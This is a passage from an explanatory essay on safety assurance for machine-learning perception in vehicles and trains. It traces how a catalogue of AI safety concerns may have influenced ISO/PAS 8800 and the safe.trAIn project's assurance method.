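total loss = ordinary loss + λ × rule violation

Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and engineers assume that nobody on foot covers more than 8 metres in that time. If the network predicts a point 12 metres away, it violates the limit by 4 metres. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, this adds 2 to the loss. Calculating the penalty doesn't require a label, so engineers can also apply it to unlabelled scenes. Schwalbe includes such "soft training constraints" in her overview of methods for making perception networks safer.

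Knowledge can also correct a network's interpretation of an image. In related work, the Lamarr Institute's *Plants don’t walk on the street* describes a method that uses probabilistic soft logic, in which statements have truth values between 0 and 1. For a rule of the form "if A, then B", the usual measure of violation is:

violation = max(0, A − B)

One example is the rule that an object on the road is not a plant. If "on the road" has a value of 0.9 and the network gives "plant" 0.6, then "not a plant" has a value of 0.4 and the violation is 0.5. Lowering "plant" to 0.2 reduces the violation to 0.1, so the rule favours other interpretations, such as a pedestrian. But a fallen branch is an exception, because it is a plant on the road. The method therefore allows loose rules as well as strict ones, and engineers can tune them with labelled images. If the images contain hardly any fallen branches,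 the tuned rule may still be too strict.

These aims overlap with several concerns on the project's list. Learning from fewer examples would help with unrepresentative data and rare critical situations. Plausibility appears under the same name in both projects, and fortiss's hope of improving interpretability corresponds to the concern about incomprehensible behaviour. Knowledge is less useful against other concerns. Knowing traffic rules, for example, doesn't help detect test images that leaked into the training set. Knowledge can also make some problems worse, because a system that relies on pedestrians to obey red lights will be less prepared for someone who runs across on red.

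Shared partners and similar aims are only circumstantial evidence that the list influenced KI Wissen. Scarce data and implausible outputs are common problems in automated driving, and researchers who wanted to use human knowledge would have worked on them without any list. An influence is possible but unproven without stronger evidence, such as a KI Wissen document showing that the project used the concerns to choose or judge its methods.

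### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024, after its members voted on the final draft between 21 August and 16 October. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full International Standard. The 172-page document applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't detail particular methods such as DNNs, so it is much broader than the list of concerns.

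ISO describes ISO/PAS 8800 as tailoring or extending two existing standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. According to the certification company UL Solutions, the document tailors parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262, which deal with system development, software development and supporting processes.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO 21448 doesn't apply to the unit because it works without interpreting the surrounding traffic. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar case, a network that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. The study uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, on the grounds that they are sufficient for a system without complex sensors.

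Work under the specification begins with an assurance argument and safety requirements for the AI system, followed by data management and model development. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers should derive the requirements from inputs including the system's intended function, the definition of its input space, safety analyses and any insufficiencies that emerge in use. A list of concerns could help with the safety analyses, but it would be only one input among several.

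ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't specify how good a detector must be. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. The document also excludes hazard analysis. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that no such translation exists for cars at SAE Level 3, which drive themselves under some conditions but may prompt a person to take over. KI Absicherung had left much the same gap between the risk to pedestrians and a detector's miss rate.

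### How closely the specification matches the list

The most striking similarity is in how the two documents explain errors. ISO proposes a causal model for understanding "the sources of functional insufficiencies in the AI system" and derives requirements and risk-reduction measures from it. Abrecht and colleagues define a safety concern in a similar way, but both documents build on the cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

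*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) is another possible source for the specification besides the Bosch list, though this link is also only an inference. The paper analyses a pedestrian detector in a table that links each class of error to an insufficiency and its causes, and lists measures for design time and for operation, each with a metric. The analysis accounts for trade-offs between these measures. For example, if nothing in the moving car can reliably catch a missed pedestrian, the measures taken during development have to achieve more. The table is close to the project's pairing of concerns with metrics and mitigations, and the paper's title also uses the term "causal model".

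The table compares the project's twelve concerns with the specification's headings by topic. The last column is a judgement of how specifically each heading matches the concern.

| Project's concern | Nearest heading or headings in ISO/PAS 8800 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Dataset safety analysis; dataset requirements development | Broad |
| Inadequate ODD specification | Refinement of the input space definition | Close |
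| Distributional shift over time | Field data collection; AI re-training and re-validation | Close |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Field risk evaluation | Loose |
| Train/test data separation | Principles for data-driven AI model training and evaluation | Loose |
| Labelling quality | Dataset verification | Loose |
| Unreliable confidence information | Safety requirements to manage uncertainty | Unclear |
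| Brittleness | Safety-related properties of AI systems | Broad |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Safety-related properties of AI systems | Broad |
| Insufficient plausibility | None | None |
| Safety-relevant metric | Error classification based on the safety impact; evaluation of safety-related performance | Close |
| Lack of algorithmic efficiency | None | None |

A topic without its own heading may still appear in the text. The match for confidence is unclear because "uncertainty" can mean the uncertainty in a network's output for an image or an engineer's doubt about the network. For brittleness, ISO also refers readers to a separate technical report on the robustness of neural networks.

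Most of these matches are weak evidence of influence, because any sensible standard for machine learning would discuss data, metrics and changes after release. Matches on plausibility or efficiency would be stronger evidence, since few other lists treat either as a separate safety problem. However, neither has its own heading in ISO/PAS 8800.

The two documents also differ in structure, as the Bosch list starts from weaknesses, whereas the chapters of ISO/PAS 8800 mostly follow the order of the work, from requirements through data and testing to operation. An engineer worried about labels would find them in one place on the list but might have to look through several steps of the ISO dataset life cycle, such as requirements, verification and maintenance. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter and an annex on architectural and development measures, which correspond to the project's mitigations.

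Some headings in ISO/PAS 8800 resemble the project's safety argument more than its list of safety concerns. The document includes an example structure for an assurance argument, an example of STPA (the hazard analysis method that the partners used) and a section called "Categories of evidence". Burton and colleagues had proposed four categories of evidence in their 2022 chapter on the project's approach. STPA and assurance arguments are common in safety engineering, so these parallels are at most weak evidence that the project influenced the document.

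### Who connected the project with the standard

On 21 June 2022, Fraunhofer IAIS announced the project's final event and wrote that the partners' results would go to the committees for ISO/PAS 8800 and to ASAM, an association that develops technical standards for vehicle testing and simulation. This statement of intent doesn't show that the committees or ASAM received or used the results, and "results" could mean the method for building a safety argument rather than the list.

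The most direct claim that the safety concerns influenced ISO/PAS 8800 comes from Abrecht and colleagues, who wrote the list themselves. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, they write that the concept of safety concerns has "already inspired" upcoming standards such as ISO/PAS 8800. Later in the paper, they only hope that safety concerns "can be considered in upcoming standards", and cite the planned standard on AI in road vehicles as an example. The two statements are compatible if the committee had taken up the general idea but not the revised list. They don't identify any clause that came from the concerns.

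The best-documented connection is through Simon Burton, scientific director of safety assurance at Fraunhofer IKS, which was a partner in KI Absicherung. Fraunhofer IKS (2023) describes him as the head of an international ISO expert group working on a safety standard for AI in road vehicles. He wrote the 2022 chapter on the project's safety argument with four co-authors, including Fabian Hüger of Volkswagen and Michael Mock, who led the paper on the project's integrated approach. Burton therefore knew the project's method well and was in a position to bring it into the standard. But an expert group has many members, and his involvement alone can't show which ideas it adopted.

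ISO says that ISO/PAS 8800 harmonises concepts from other sources, namely an annex of ISO 21448 and an annex of ISO/TS 5083, a document on automated driving systems that was still in preparation. The Bosch concerns could have reached the specification through the experts who worked on these texts, but this is speculation. There is a credible route from the project to ISO/PAS 8800, and the list's authors claim that something from the project reached the specification. Some influence is therefore plausible, more likely on the general approach than on the individual concerns.

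The wording of ISO/PAS 8800 may soon change. ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026. It has abandoned a plan to replace it with a two-part PAS and now intends to produce a full International Standard. The project for ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, registered on 7 October 2026, covers definitions and concepts. Its scope refers simply to "AI errors", whereas the 2024 scope listed output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which would contain general requirements, is at the proposal stage. Work also began in June 2026 on a technical report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, which could eventually show how engineers should apply the specification to a real function.

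### A clearer descendant on the railway

The list's influence is easier to trace in safe.trAIn, a German project that aimed to make safe, fully automated train operation possible. According to a report by Hochschule Düsseldorf, a participating university, the project concentrated on AI that detects obstacles. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) uses the project's driverless regional train to demonstrate a method for building assurance cases.

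Schnitzer and colleagues define AI safety concerns as "AI-specific, underlying issues that may negatively impact the safety of a system". Apart from the opening, the wording is almost identical to the Bosch definition of 2020, which KI Absicherung had also adopted. They credit the definition to an earlier work that contains an initial collection of concerns, which fits the Bosch paper. The wording is too similar to be a coincidence, but it could have reached them through KI Absicherung, since one co-author works at Fraunhofer IKS.

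The names of the concerns suggest that they come from several sources. "Lack of robustness" and "lack of explainability" are terms from Sämann and colleagues. Inadequate specification of the ODD is one of the three concerns that KI Absicherung added to the Bosch list. "Problems with synthetic data" and "poor model design choice" have no separate entry on the 2020 list but resemble concerns in Bosch's later revision.

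The method has four steps. An interdisciplinary team first selects the concerns that apply, for example leaving out those about synthetic data if the project doesn't use any. It then breaks each concern into goals specific enough to measure, such as performance in fog instead of "robustness" in general. Next, it turns each goal into a "verifiable requirement" that is either met or not met. Finally, the team applies metrics and mitigations, and repeats this until the system meets every requirement.

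The results go into a table that also records the development stage at which each concern arises. A safety engineer can filter the table by stage or component to see which concerns still have no measure. This restores the pairing that the 2024 Bosch revision left out and adds a test for whether each mitigation has worked.

The worked case is a network that labels each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. It covers three concerns:

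| Concern | Requirement | Metric or mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | The labelling process follows quality guidelines | Written guidelines |
| Inaccurate labels | Labellers know the guidelines | Knowledge test |
| Inaccurate labels | A person reviews more than a set share of labels | Inspection of a sample |
| Inaccurate labels | Wrong labels change performance by no more than a set amount | Sensitivity analysis |
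| Inaccurate labels | A person corrects or removes suspicious images | Software that flags likely label errors |
| Synthetic data | Performance on real and synthetic images is similar | Comparison of mean IoU |
| Synthetic data | The network's internal activity on both is similar | Comparison of neural activation patterns |
| Lack of robustness | Experts agree that deliberate attacks can be ignored | Written argument |
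| Lack of robustness | Performance is high enough under each difficult condition in the ODD | Tests on altered images |
| Lack of robustness | Performance is high enough on newly discovered difficult cases | Counterfactual analysis |

For the sensitivity analysis, engineers train the same kind of network twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately damaged ones, and test both on accurately labelled images. If the team allows a difference of 0.03 in mean IoU, scores of 0.88 for the first network and 0.86 for the second would meet the requirement. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the result applies to the network used on the train only if its training setup is the same. The result also covers only the kind of damage the engineers introduced. For example, a test with random labelling errors would not show the effect of labellers who consistently take "track" to mean only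 the metal rails.

When a team compares a network's scores on real and synthetic images, it also needs to set a minimum score, because a network with a mean IoU of 0.40 on both would pass the comparison and still be useless. The scores can also match by chance, for instance if the real test set happens to contain easier weather, so Schnitzer and colleagues want the datasets to be similar in other respects. They also add a comparison of activation patterns, meaning how strongly the network's neurons respond to each kind of image. If the patterns differ too much, the synthetic images are questionable even if the scores are similar.

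The robustness requirement sets a separate threshold for each condition, such as sensor noise, bad weather or dirt on the lens, so a bad result in one condition counts even if the average is good.

The team excluded deliberate attacks because they were very unlikely according to the project's risk analysis, and because experts still dispute the benefit of training against them. Willers and colleagues had taken physical attacks on cars, such as stickers, more seriously. So the same concern can lead to different requirements in different projects, which supports Bosch's decision to separate the problems from their remedies.

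Schnitzer and colleagues aim to demonstrate the "absence" of safety concerns, but their case only shows how to organise an argument about the track detector. It can't establish that the concerns are absent or that the detector is safe, because the thresholds are symbols without values, which experts would have to choose for each system. Schnitzer and colleagues also say that the metrics in the example may not provide sufficient evidence.

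Safe AI Engineering, a later project on road vehicles, also continues some of this work. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes deriving safety requirements and acceptance criteria from standards and analysing how causes and effects contribute to uncertainty. The institute writes the requirements as design contracts, much like the safety contract in Burton and colleagues' pedestrian example. This suggests continuity with KI Absicherung's safety argument, but contracts don't depend on a particular list of weaknesses. Whether the project also uses the catalogue is unclear.
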